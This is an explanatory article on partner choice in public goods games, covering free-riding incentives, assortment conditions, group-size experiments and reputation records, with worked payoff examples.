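# Partner choice in public goods games: reputation, group size and cooperation

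## The public goods game and the choice of partners

A public goods game is a model, and often a laboratory experiment, in which the members of a group decide separately how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a fixed number and divides the result equally among all the members, including those who paid nothing. Economists use the game to study goods that benefit a whole group but that its members have little private reason to provide. Biologists use it to study how helping others could have evolved. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* (Thomas, Næss and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem among reindeer herders in northern Norway. A fence along a shared border serves the herders on both sides, so each side does better if the other repairs it.

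A member who contributes nothing and still takes a share is called a free rider or, in the evolutionary literature, a defector. A member who contributes is called a contributor or cooperator. In the standard game, players are assigned to groups. Partner choice gives them some say over whom they play with, and whether this helps contributors depends on the incentives they start with.

### Why free-riding pays

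Suppose each player starts with an endowment *e* and contributes *g* of it. Let *G* be the sum of everyone's contributions, *r* the multiplier and *n* the number of players who share the pot. Then each player ends with

$$\text{payoff} = e - g + \frac{r}{n}\,G$$

The fraction *r*/*n* is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the amount each member receives for each token anyone contributes. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave groups of four players 20 tokens each and set the MPCR at 0.4, so the multiplier *r* was 1.6. Many later experiments copied these numbers, and they make a convenient example. The table assumes each player gives either everything or nothing.

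| Contributors in the group of four | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Group total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 128 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 96 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 32 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

Take a player whose three companions all contribute. Contributing brings that player 32 tokens and free-riding brings 44. If the three companions all keep their money, contributing brings 8 and free-riding 20. The gap is 12 tokens in every case, because a player who contributes gives up 20 tokens and gets only 8 of them back. In general a contributed token changes the contributor's own payoff by −1 + *r*/*n*, which is negative whenever *r* is below *n*. The same token changes the group's total by −1 + *r*, which is positive whenever *r* is above 1. Between those two limits, each player does best by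 free-riding and the group does best if nobody does. (If *r* is larger than *n*, a token returns more than a token to whoever contributed it, and the conflict disappears.)

In the example, one free rider among four gains 12 tokens and costs the other three 8 each, 24 in all. If all four players free ride, they finish with 20 tokens each when they could have had 32.

Most groups in the laboratory begin with substantial contributions, contrary to the prediction from self-interest, but the contributions then shrink. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, a survey of 62 papers, attribute the decline to players who are willing to contribute but switch to free-riding once they see others in their group doing it. In the tenth and last round of Fehr and Gächter's ordinary games, between 53 and 75 percent of players contributed nothing, so self-interest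 predicts the end of the game fairly well.

### How models represent evolution

Evolutionary models drop the assumption that players reason about their payoffs. A player simply has a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common, because other players copy them or because their bearers leave more offspring. The usual way to write this down is the replicator equation, here in the form that *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (2023) uses. If *x* is the share of contributors in a very large population, and *f*<sub>C</sub> and *f*<sub>D</sub> are the average payoffs of contributors and free riders, then

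$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_C - f_D)$$

Contributors spread when they earn more on average than free riders and decline when they earn less. Suppose that groups form at random and that every contributor pays a cost *c*. The other *n* − 1 members of any player's group then include, on average, (*n* − 1)*x* contributors, and each of these adds *rc*/*n* to the player's payoff, whether or not the player contributes. A contributor also pays *c* and recovers *rc*/*n* of it, so contributors earn *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) less on average, whatever the value of *x*. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) also gives this result. With the numbers above, the difference is the same 12 tokens. Contributors therefore decline from any starting point and eventually vanish, although a population made up entirely of them would earn *c*(*r* − 1) each, also 12 tokens, and a population of free riders earns nothing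 from the game.

Free riders earn more than contributors if both meet the same mix of partners, but contributors can earn more if the mix differs. If contributors only share a pot with contributors, and free riders with free riders, contributors earn 32 tokens and free riders 20, even though a free rider earns more than a contributor in any single mixed group. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, find an instance of it in a model where some players exclude free riders. The reversal doesn't require complete separation, but contributors must meet other contributors more often than free riders do, by a margin that depends on *r* and *n*.

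### Partner choice and two other replies to free-riding

Partner choice is any rule that lets players influence whom they share a pot with. The choice may be one-sided, or mutual, where both sides have to agree. Many laboratory games don't allow partner choice. *Why humans might help strangers* calls this a forced-play structure and doubts that it resembles ordinary life, where people can usually seek out good partners and end relationships that don't benefit them.

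Punishment is one of two older answers to free-riding that leave the group's membership unchanged. In half of Fehr and Gächter's games, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce somebody's earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's income from that round, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten. Average contributions stayed between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment, and in groups that kept the same members, 82.5 percent of players contributed everything in the final round. But punishers pay for a benefit that the whole group shares, so contributors who leave the punishing to others do better than those who take part. Sasaki and Uchida add that a lone punisher in a population of free riders has to punish nearly everyone and is eliminated.

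The other answer is to withhold one's own contribution in reply. When two players meet repeatedly, this strategy is called tit for tat, and a player cooperates only if the partner cooperated last time. According to *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection are calibrated by estimates of how easily others can switch partners*, such strategies did well in early models because agents could neither choose nor leave their partners. Withholding works much less well in a group. A contributor in the four-player game who stops contributing takes 8 tokens from the free rider and 8 from each other contributor, who may then stop as well. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson concluded in 1988 that reciprocity cannot explain cooperation in sizable groups. Takezawa, in *Revisiting 'The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups'*, calls that premature, since the results change a good deal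 if players gradually adjust their contributions to the group's average instead of stopping altogether.

Partner choice targets only the free rider, who loses access to what the contributors go on producing. It is not wholly separate from the other two, though. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) point out in *Biological trade and markets* that walking away from a partner hurts that partner in much the same way as withholding does. Free riders can also change partners, exploiting one group after another and moving on before anybody responds. *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field, suggests better detection of cheats and a cost for switching as remedies.

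### Four forms of choice

Players can pick the other members of their group. In the model of *Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* (2009), each player in a network draws a fixed number of partners from their neighbours. A neighbour with a better reputation, meaning a better record of past contributions, is more likely to be drawn. The neighbours have no say in the choice. To pick partners, players need information about individuals before the game begins.

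A rule can also sort players by what they gave, grouping high contributors together and low contributors together. Players don't choose their partners under such a rule, but their contributions affect whom they play with. Guido and colleagues include experiments in which the researcher sorts the players, sometimes without their knowledge. Secret sorting can protect contributors from free riders, but it can hardly get free riders to give more.

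Leaving a group requires the least information, since a player only has to notice that the group is doing badly. The player also doesn't need anyone's consent. The strategy of staying while the other members contribute enough and leaving when they do not is called conditional dissociation. It requires a better group to move to, and it does not stop free riders from joining that group too.

Finally, a group can refuse a player entry or expel a member. An excluded player, unlike one who is fined, gets no share of the pot. In the earlier example, three contributors earned 24 tokens each while the free rider earned 44. If they expel the free rider and the multiplier stays at 1.6, they divide the 96 tokens in the pot three ways and get 32 each. Sasaki and Uchida call expulsion self-serving because it can raise the payoffs of those who impose it, whereas punishment lowers the punisher's own payoff.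 This gain depends on the group being no worse off with fewer members. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), an early model of expulsion, considers the harder case where the remaining members would rather not shrink the group, so their threat to expel may not be credible. Even then, expulsion can promote cooperation.

### Where the idea came from

Economists first encountered partner choice as a question about towns. *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout, 1956) responds to the argument that no market can settle how much to spend on public goods, because residents who hope to escape the tax have reason to understate how much they want a park or school. Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want by moving. If residents can move freely, know what each town offers and have many towns to choose from, each will go to the one whose services and taxes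 suit them best. Towns can also limit their size. In one example, a community that needs a 500-yard beach for its ideal population of 13,000 uses zoning to keep out new arrivals once it is full.

In Tiebout's model, no one can free ride inside a town because every resident has to pay the tax. People can free ride when contributions are voluntary. Guido and colleagues report that in the first laboratory test, which Karl-Martin Ehrhart and Claudia Keser ran in 1999, free riders kept trying to join the groups of contributors, and the contributors kept leaving to form new ones.

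Biologists came to the idea through trade between animals. In *Biological markets*, Noë and Hammerstein (1994) objected that most theories of cooperation took a pair of partners as given and dealt with how each could keep the other from cheating. They pointed out that in many cases an animal can compare the offers of several partners, which then have to outbid one another. In their invented example, a snake guards a nest, and a bird lays its eggs there and shades the snake's eggs with its tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. The bird raises five young if its tail is short, three if it is long, and none without a nest. When only one bird applies, the snake gains by accepting it whatever its tail length, so short tails evolve. When two birds compete for the place, the snake takes the one with the longer tail. Each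 bird then does better with a long tail whatever the other has, so competition favors long tails even though a bird with a nest raises fewer young with one.

A public goods group is a different kind of market. Its members all offer the same thing, they share with the whole group rather than one partner, and they can cheat, which Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left out of their model. But members still face pressure to outbid rivals. The biologist Gilbert Roberts called this competitive altruism, in which people competing to be chosen benefit from looking more generous than their rivals. Barclay (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, treats public generosity as a costly signal that earns the giver better access to cooperative relationships and more cooperation within them. *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game* reports evidence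 of competitive altruism from an experiment in which players contributed more when they had a chance of being selected.

### Group size and the pool of candidates

Group size, *n*, is the number of players who share one pot, and the candidate pool is everyone from whom a group's members can come. Fehr and Gächter's sessions with changing groups had a pool of 24 people and groups of 4. Only *n* appears in the payoff formula, but the size of the pool matters for partner choice because it determines how many alternatives a player has and how many records somebody must keep.

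In a pool of 50 people, 40 of them contributors, perfect choice could form ten groups of four without a free rider, and a contributor who ended up in a bad group would have others to try. The same pool could form only one group of 40 without free riders, and that group would need every contributor. If groups were drawn at random, a contributor's companions would all be contributors about half the time in a group of four and practically never in a group of 40.

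Theorists disagree about whether partner choice still protects contributors when *n* is large. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, expect this protection to weaken. They treat choosing and switching partners as a form of reciprocity, and argue that reciprocity weakens as groups grow because each member has to keep track of more people. Contributors also get back less of each token as more people divide it, unless the multiplier grows with the group. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, contrast this view with a prediction from competitive altruism and biological markets that larger groups mean more rivals for each good partner, so a reputation for generosity should be worth more in them. Strictly, this competition increases with the number of candidates for a place. Enlarging the group does not by itself add candidates, and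 it gives every free rider who gets in more people to exploit.

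## How group size changes the incentive to free-ride

In the four-player game, a contributor gives up 20 tokens and gets 8 back. The loss in a group of 40 would depend on what happens to the multiplier as the group grows. Researchers have set the multiplier in two ways, and a "larger group" means nearly opposite things under the two approaches.

A fixed-*r* comparison keeps the multiplier constant, so larger groups split the return on each token among more people. With *r* at 1.6, the MPCR falls from 0.4 in a group of four to 0.08 in a group of 20 and 0.04 in a group of 40. A player who contributes all 20 tokens loses 12 of them in a group of four, 18.4 in a group of 20 and 19.2 in a group of 40. If everyone contributes all their tokens, each member still ends with 32 instead of 20, whatever the size of the group.

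Holding the MPCR fixed keeps each member's return per token constant, so the multiplier *r* must grow with the group. If each member gets 0.4 from every token, *r* rises from 1.6 in a group of 4 to 8 in a group of 20 and 16 in a group of 40. The contributor's loss stays at 12 tokens, but full contribution leaves each member with 160 tokens in a group of 20 and 320 in a group of 40. Wu and colleagues call the private loss from contributing the temptation and the benefit of full contribution the gain. Increasing group size raises the temptation when *r* is fixed and the gain when the MPCR is fixed.

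A hunted animal is close to the fixed-*r* case, because each additional person who eats from it leaves less for the rest. A lighthouse is close to the fixed-MPCR case, because an additional ship doesn't reduce the light available to others. Many real goods fall somewhere in between.

### How much assortment contributors need

Partner choice can make contributors better off than free riders by placing them in groups where more of the other members contribute. Let *p*<sub>C</sub> be the chance that a contributor's fellow member is a contributor, and *p*<sub>D</sub> the same chance for a free rider. The assortment is *a* = *p*<sub>C</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub>.

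As in random groups, contributing costs a player *c* and returns *rc*/*n*. But the other members now bring a contributor (*n* − 1)*p*<sub>C</sub> × *rc*/*n* on average, and a free rider (*n* − 1)*p*<sub>D</sub> × *rc*/*n*. Contributors earn more if

$$-c + \frac{rc}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,a\bigr] > 0$$

which is the same as

$$a > \frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}$$

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, derived an equivalent condition from the average number of contributors each type meets. Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, used the definition of *a* given here and derived the same difference in payoffs.

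In the four-player game with *r* at 1.6, the assortment threshold is 0.5. If three in four of a contributor's groupmates contribute, compared with one in four of a free rider's, both types end with 26 tokens on average. Any stronger assortment puts contributors ahead.

Each additional contributor in the group adds *rc*/*n* to a player's payoff, so a player needs *n*/*r* − 1 of them to make up the loss from contributing. In the example that is 1.5 people, or half of the three other members. The table gives this number and the required assortment for a fixed multiplier of 3 and for a fixed MPCR of 0.4.

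| Group size | MPCR if *r* = 3 | Extra contributors needed | Required *a* | *r* if MPCR = 0.4 | Extra contributors needed | Required *a* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 2.33 | 0.26 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 5.67 | 0.30 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.075 | 12.33 | 0.32 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 32.33 | 0.33 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.02 |

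With *r* fixed at 3, the required assortment nearly triples between groups of 4 and groups of 20. It then rises by less than 0.04 more, however large the group becomes, because it approaches 1/*r*. A contributor in a group of 100 needs far more additional contributors than one in a group of 20, but also has far more companions. With the MPCR fixed at 0.4, a contributor needs 1.5 additional contributors at any group size. This is much easier to achieve among 99 companions than among three, so the required assortment falls almost to zero in large groups.

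The limit is 1/*r* because contributors in a very large group with a fixed multiplier get almost nothing back from their own tokens and depend almost entirely on other people's. The condition then becomes *ra* > 1, which is Hamilton's rule, under which altruism spreads if the benefit, multiplied by the relatedness of giver and receiver, exceeds the cost. Fletcher and Doebeli argue that kinship is only one way to satisfy the rule, since all that matters is that contributors receive more help than free riders do. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, also treat positive assortment as a requirement when contributors gain nothing from their own contributions.

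A small increase in the multiplier *r* is enough to offset a larger group. To keep the required assortment at 0.5, *r* has to rise from 1.6 in a group of four to 1.90 in a group of 20 and 1.95 in a group of 40, and it never has to exceed 2. Holding the MPCR fixed instead raises *r* to 16 in a group of 40, far more than contributors need. So even modest economies of scale can make it easier to contribute in larger groups, at least as far as payoffs are concerned.

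When contributors and free riders are completely separated, *a* is 1 and contributors do better in a group of any size, provided the multiplier *r* is above 1. Fletcher and Doebeli also consider the opposite extreme, in which every group contains exactly one contributor. Each free rider then shares a group with a contributor, but no contributor shares a group with another, so *a* is negative and contributors do worse even if *r* exceeds the group size.

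The size of the candidate pool also affects the incentive to free-ride, but less than group size does. Contributors cannot be their own companions, so they draw from a pool with one contributor fewer than free riders do. In a pool of *N* players, random grouping therefore gives an *a* of −1/(*N* − 1), and contributors do better only if *r* exceeds *n*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *n*). *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses this bound. Fehr and Gächter drew groups of four from a pool of 24, which gives a bound of 4.6, slightly above the 4 for a very large pool. For groups of 12 from the same pool, the bound is 23. If the whole pool forms a single group, no multiplier is high enough, and choosing among candidates can't help because nobody is left to choose. In the model of repeated games in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*,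 more players in a game worsen the prospects for cooperation, while larger populations tend to improve them, at least in games between two players.

Cooney and colleagues modelled a population in which, at each step, one member reproduces with a probability that depends on its payoff and another dies. They showed that any rise in assortment, *a*, makes contributors more likely to increase in number, however strongly payoffs affect reproduction. By the payoff formula, an increase of 0.1 in *a* is worth about as much to a contributor in a group of 20 as in a group of 100 if *r* is fixed, but about five times as much in the group of 100 if the MPCR is fixed.

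Assortment can arise without partner choice. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods game* (2011) models players on a square lattice who play with their neighbours and copy successful ones, so contributors tend to end up next to each other. In this model, very large groups could promote cooperation further.

### Assumptions behind the condition

The derivation assumes that every contribution is worth the same amount, that all groups are the same size, and that contributors and free riders play the same number of games. The first assumption is often false for real goods, and partner choice can make the other two false.

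According to *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024), the return on a real public good almost certainly rises or falls with the number of contributors, so free-riding may no longer be each player's best choice. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single number for assortment isn't enough in such games, which require the probability of every possible group composition. For example, if a good works only when all four members contribute, a contributor who is joined by three others half the time and none the other half does better than one who is joined by one half the time and two the other half, although the average number of contributors is the same. The 2026 model gives a simpler answer for random groups drawn from a finite pool. In its simulations, whether contributors did well depended on the multiplier that applied when the whole group contributed, and the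 bound above held for that multiplier whether the return changed smoothly or in a jump.

When people can choose their groups, the groups are unlikely to be equal in size, since everyone would like to join the contributors. If *r* is fixed and contributors attract more members, they get back less of each token they contribute than players in smaller groups do. Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018) show in *Generalized Social Dilemmas* that another free rider always harms a group's existing members, while another contributor can help or harm them.

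The assumption about the number of games matters most when groups can turn players away. In a population made up almost entirely of contributors, those who play the four-player game with *r* at 1.6 earn 12 tokens above their endowment every round. A rare free rider who joins three contributors earns 24 tokens above the endowment. Contributors and free riders both have contributors as companions, so assortment is zero, and by the condition free riders should spread. But a free rider who finds a group in fewer than half of the rounds earns less than the contributors do. Refusing players entry can therefore protect contributors without any assortment among those who play.

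### Experiments without partner choice

When researchers assign players to groups at random, cooperators are about as likely as free-riders to be grouped with other cooperators, and a player in a group of any size earns more by free-riding as long as the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is below 1. Many people contribute anyway, so experiments can show whether they contribute more or less as the group grows.

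Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, reported 87 experiments with 1,908 participants in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Each player had 50 tokens to divide in each of ten or more rounds. Because groups of 100 do not fit into a laboratory and are expensive to pay, most of the students logged in to a computer every few days and earned up to three points on their final course grade instead of money.

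Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.30 and of 0.75. At 0.75, group size did not discernibly affect contributions. At 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. This contradicted the common view that larger groups are worse at providing public goods. Earlier work by Isaac and Walker had supported that view only when a larger group meant a lower MPCR.

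These comparisons hold MPCR fixed, but some conditions share a multiplier, so group sizes can also be compared at a fixed *r*. The required share in this table is the threshold for *a* from the condition above.

| *r* | Smaller group | Required share | Larger group | Required share | Contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 4 players, MPCR 0.30 | 0.78 | 40 players, MPCR 0.03 | 0.83 | Similarly low in both |
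| 3 | 4 players, MPCR 0.75 | 0.11 | 10 players, MPCR 0.30 | 0.26 | Higher in the groups of 4 |
| 30 | 40 players, MPCR 0.75 | 0.01 | 100 players, MPCR 0.30 | 0.02 | No discernible difference |

Contributions differed only where the required share differed substantially. Isaac and colleagues derived the same quantity from a different assumption. They supposed that a player contributes in the hope that others will do so in the next round, and calculated how much the others would have to give for the player to end up better off than if nobody contributed. With an MPCR of 0.30, the others have to give on average 78 percent as much as the player in a group of four, but only 2 percent as much in a group of 100. The formula is the same as the threshold for assortment because in both cases the contributor has to recover the same private loss from other people's contributions.

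Across all their conditions, contributions were lower where this share was higher. In groups of 10 with an MPCR of 0.30, contributions declined more slowly when the game was longer, which also fits the idea that players contribute to influence later rounds. Contributions fell from 57.5 percent of the endowment to 6.8 percent in games of 40 rounds, and from 51 percent to 19.2 percent in a game of 60 rounds. But the idea can't explain why some players still gave in the last round, when there were no later rounds to influence. In the tenth round of two groups of 100, 37 and 39 percent of players contributed nothing, and 15 to 20 percent contributed everything.

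The design may have exaggerated the advantage of large groups because students often missed rounds, and the computer recorded each missed decision as a contribution of zero. In the later rounds at an MPCR of 0.30, the share of missed decisions reached about 60 percent in groups of four, compared with 35 to 45 percent in groups of 100. Part of the gap could therefore come from students failing to log in, which may or may not count as free-riding. Isaac and colleagues also ran three sessions with 40 players who sat in laboratories in Indiana and Arizona at the same time and earned cash. Contributions in these sessions were even higher than in the groups that played for course credit.

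Li, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, repeated the comparison between groups of 10 and 100 at an MPCR of 0.3. Their players were 1,218 students at two summer camps at Xiamen University, who played for cash on their own phones and laptops. Contributions in groups of 100 were no higher than in groups of 10 in either year, even though full contribution would have paid ten times as much in the large groups, where the multiplier was 30 instead of 3. Contributions at both sizes resembled those in the small groups of 1994. Li and colleagues did classify more players as free riders in the small groups and more as altruists in the large groups.

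### One-shot games

In a single-round game, players can't contribute to influence what others do later. Wu and colleagues used such a game to compare group sizes, with 820 Americans recruited through the online labour marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each player had 20 tokens. The researchers fixed either the multiplier at 1.6 or the marginal per capita return (MPCR) at 0.4. Groups of four played the same game in both cases, because a multiplier of 1.6 divided among four players gives an MPCR of 0.4.

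| | 4 players | 20 players | 40 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean contribution at *r* = 1.6 | 13.63 | 11.02 | 12.71 |
| Required *a* at *r* = 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Mean contribution at MPCR = 0.4 | 13.63 | 14.08 | 13.16 |
| Required *a* at MPCR = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

At fixed *r*, contributions were significantly lower in groups of 20 than in groups of four, but not in groups of 40 than in groups of four. Wu and colleagues found this surprising, because the temptation to free-ride is greatest in groups of 40. They suggest that less cooperative people may have been more likely to abandon the study in large groups, which would make groups of 40 look more generous than they were, but they had no data on who dropped out. The result may also be less surprising than it seems, because groups of 40 did not differ significantly from groups of 20, and the temptation hardly changes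 between those sizes (18.4 tokens in groups of 20, 19.2 in groups of 40). The data are compatible with a modest decline from four players to 20 that then levels off.

At fixed MPCR, group size had no significant effect, although the gain from full contribution was 25 times as large in a group of 40 as in a group of four. Each token gave a 0.05 percent chance of a two-dollar bonus, so the whole endowment was worth only two cents. But insensitivity to the gain may be common in one-shot games. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that contributions did not rise with the MPCR, in samples large enough to detect a difference of 15 percentage points. Earlier studies had found first-period differences of 17 to 30 points for similarly large increases in the MPCR.

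Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, did find a large effect of size at a fixed MPCR, also on Mechanical Turk. Each player had 10 cents and received half of the group's total contributions. The mean contribution was 3.92 cents in groups of four and 6.91 cents in groups of 40. The share of complete free riders fell from 48 percent in the small groups to 21 percent in the large ones, while the share who gave everything rose from 31 to 61 percent. The sample was small, with 62 people in one condition and 66 in the other.

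Barcelo and Capraro also ran a related game in which a player could pay 10 cents to produce 30 cents for the other players to share. Contributors get no share of what their own contribution produces, so each loses 10 cents by contributing, whatever the group size. If everyone contributes, each ends with 30 cents. Cooperation fell from 41 percent in pairs to 26 percent in groups of 11. The required assortment is one third at both sizes, so it can't explain the decline. Barcelo and Capraro conclude that size itself discourages cooperation and that only a growing benefit can reverse this. They ask how fast the benefit would have to grow for larger groups to cooperate more. The answer is easy to calculate for payoffs but remains unknown for behaviour.

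### A public good that stops growing

Many goods stop gaining value after a certain amount of contributions, as when a hospital that needs 50 litres of blood receives a fifty-first. Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019), in *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, studied such a good by having the same people play in groups of different sizes. Each player could keep 10 points or contribute them. Each contributor added 5 points to everyone's earnings until the number of contributors reached a critical mass, which was 10 in one version and 20 in the other.

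In an experiment by Pereda and colleagues, cooperation increased steadily with group size. They had expected it to peak in groups near the critical mass, but the critical mass made no difference. They estimated that each additional member raised the odds that a player would contribute by about 1.7 percent, so the odds were about 1.8 times as high in a group of 40 as in a group of 5. Most people hardly reacted to group size. About half never contributed, and just under a tenth always did. An earlier experiment by Capraro and Barcelo with groups of 3 to 100 had found a peak at 15 players, but Pereda and colleagues suspect that this result was an outlier.

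The order of the sessions weakens this result. All the participants played one round every two weeks over several months, starting in groups of 40 and finishing in groups of 5. If their willingness to contribute faded over time, the data would look the same as if they disliked small groups. They learned nothing about the others' choices until the end, which rules out disappointment with free riders as a cause but not fatigue. Of the 200 people who signed up, 107 made every decision. Those who dropped out had cooperated about as often as those who stayed.

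Group size can also have no effect on average behaviour when there is no incentive to free-ride. In *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* (Artinger and Vulkan, 2016), players could invest £5 in a project that paid off only if more than two thirds of the group invested. Players who did not invest received nothing from the project, so their only reason to stay out was doubt that enough others would invest. Between 66 and 72 percent invested in groups of every size from 4 to 100. The share of investors needed for success was the same at every size, and players seem to have responded to that share rather than to the number of strangers they had to trust. Men and women invested at similar rates in small groups, but at 57 and 78 percent in groups of 100.

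### Why the results differ

Separating the two comparisons resolves some of the disagreement. In the fixed-*r* comparisons above, larger groups contributed about as much as smaller ones or less. With a fixed MPCR, they mostly contributed as much or more, with at least one exception. Pereda and colleagues report that Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) found that contributions in small groups fell with group size when the MPCR was high and did not change when it was low.

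The effect of enlarging a group also depends on the MPCR. In a group of four with an MPCR of 0.75, a contributor breaks even if each of the others gives 11 percent as much, so adding members can lower this threshold only slightly. With an MPCR of 0.30 the threshold is 78 percent, and adding members can lower it much more. This may be why Isaac and colleagues found an effect of group size at 0.30 and none at 0.75.

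It can't explain why Li and colleagues found no effect at 0.30. They suggest that players were less generous because they were playing for money, but the 1994 cash sessions with 40 players are evidence against this. The students at Xiamen were applicants for graduate study in economics, attending a camp that included the entrance examinations, so they may have been more inclined to compete. The American students also had days between rounds and could talk to each other outside the experiment, although they would have had trouble finding out who was in their group. The difference could also be due to chance, because Isaac and colleagues ran only three groups of 100 at each MPCR. Players who see the group's total after every round influence one another, so a group of 100 provides much less evidence than 100 separate people would.

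Expectations probably account for part of the variation. Gächter and Marino Fages start from the finding that people contribute more when they expect others to, and they measure preferences and beliefs separately to explain the effects of group size and MPCR. In Wu and colleagues' fixed-*r* comparison, players in groups of four expected an average of 11.48 tokens from the others, compared with 9.64 in groups of 20 and 10.87 in groups of 40. Actual contributions followed the same pattern. People can infer little from group size about what strangers will do, so larger groups could easily raise expectations in some experiments and lower them in others.

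Pooling the studies doesn't settle the matter. Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experiments found a positive effect of group size that was significant only at the 10 percent level. Barcelo and Capraro call this a moderate positive effect, while Li and colleagues call it insignificant.

Size has a much clearer effect when a group has to organise itself. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let players set up institutions to make one another cooperate, for example through sanctions or binding commitments. Such institutions work well in groups of four but almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve. Forms of partner choice that need the whole group's consent may run into the same difficulty, while a player can leave a group without anyone else's consent.

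## Reputation: recording who has contributed

Contributors can meet other contributors more often than free riders do only if somebody can tell the two apart. Players can't see each other's intentions, so they have to go by past behavior. A player's reputation is whatever information about their past contributions reaches other people. Számadó, Balliet and colleagues (2021), in *The language of cooperation*, call the evidence that reputation and gossip promote cooperation overwhelming, but say that important details of reputation systems are still unclear. One gap is group games. Duca and Nax (2018), in *Groups and scores*, point out that earlier experiments with reputation scores had studied players in pairs, where a player can help a contributor and refuse a free rider. In a public goods group, a single contribution goes to contributors and free riders alike.

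### What a record contains

Suppose a player contributes in five rounds and free rides in the sixth. If reputation is the share of rounds in which the player contributed, it is 83 percent. If it is an image score, which starts at zero, rises by one with every contribution and falls by one with every refusal, it is 4. In many models, reputation is only a label, good or bad, that depends on the last action, so this player is labelled bad.

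A long-run average is slow to reflect a change in behavior. Someone who gives nothing for five rounds and 20 tokens in each of the next five has an average of 10, the same as someone who gave 10 throughout. Kamei and Putterman, in *Play it Again*, note that people who start out too pessimistic can get stuck with a bad average that they would gladly revise. A record of recent rounds solves this problem, but it also makes a bad reputation easy to repair. If only the last round counts, a habitual free rider can look like a good player after one contribution.

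Image scores and last-action labels ignore who a player was interacting with. A contributor who holds back because the rest of the group are free riders gets the same bad mark as they do. More elaborate rules excuse a good player who withholds help from a bad one. Theorists have found eight such rules, known as the leading eight, that sustain cooperation between pairs of players. But an observer must know the reputation of everyone the player was interacting with to apply them, which is one person in a pair and 19 in a group of 20.

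Often people can see only what the group produced, not what each member contributed. Nax, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions*, call the resulting record a group score, because each member gets the same mark. A free rider among three contributors gets the same score as they do, so the score is of little use for picking out individuals. Duca and Nax report that theory predicts no lasting cooperation when players have no other information.

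Models also differ in who holds the record. The simplest assumption is a public list that everyone reads and agrees on. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023), each player instead keeps a private opinion of every other player. A population of 60 then holds 3,540 opinions, and two people can disagree about a third even if neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

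### How records go wrong

People sometimes fail to contribute when they mean to, and observers sometimes misread what they see. In the simulations by Wei and colleagues, players outside a group observed its game 90 percent of the time and mistook one action in twenty for its opposite. People also forget reputations. If a player forgets each groupmate's reputation with probability ε, the chance of remembering all of them is (1 − ε)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If ε is 5 percent, that chance is 86 percent in a group of four, 38 percent in a group of 20 and 14 percent in a group of 40. The formula comes from *Reputation based on punishment rather than generosity allows for evolution of cooperation* (dos Santos and Wedekind, 2015), whose model treats a forgotten player as a stranger.

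Observing a player several times reduces the errors. Suppose a player behaves consistently and observers misread one action in five, with independent mistakes. A label based on one action is then right 80 percent of the time, and a label based on the majority of three actions about 90 percent. However, more information doesn't always help. In the model of *Indirect Reciprocity With Negative Assortment and Limited Information Can Promote Cooperation*, giving more information to players who condition their help on reputation can make free-riding worse, and cooperation is harder to stabilise if gathering and storing that information lowers those players' payoffs.

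Gossip spreads records of who has contributed to people who were not present. Vilone, Giardini and Paolucci (2014), in *Partner selection supports reputation-based cooperation in a Public Goods Game*, consider its low cost an advantage over punishment. Players have little to gain by leaving gossip to someone else, since passing on news costs them almost nothing. However, false news costs just as little to spread.

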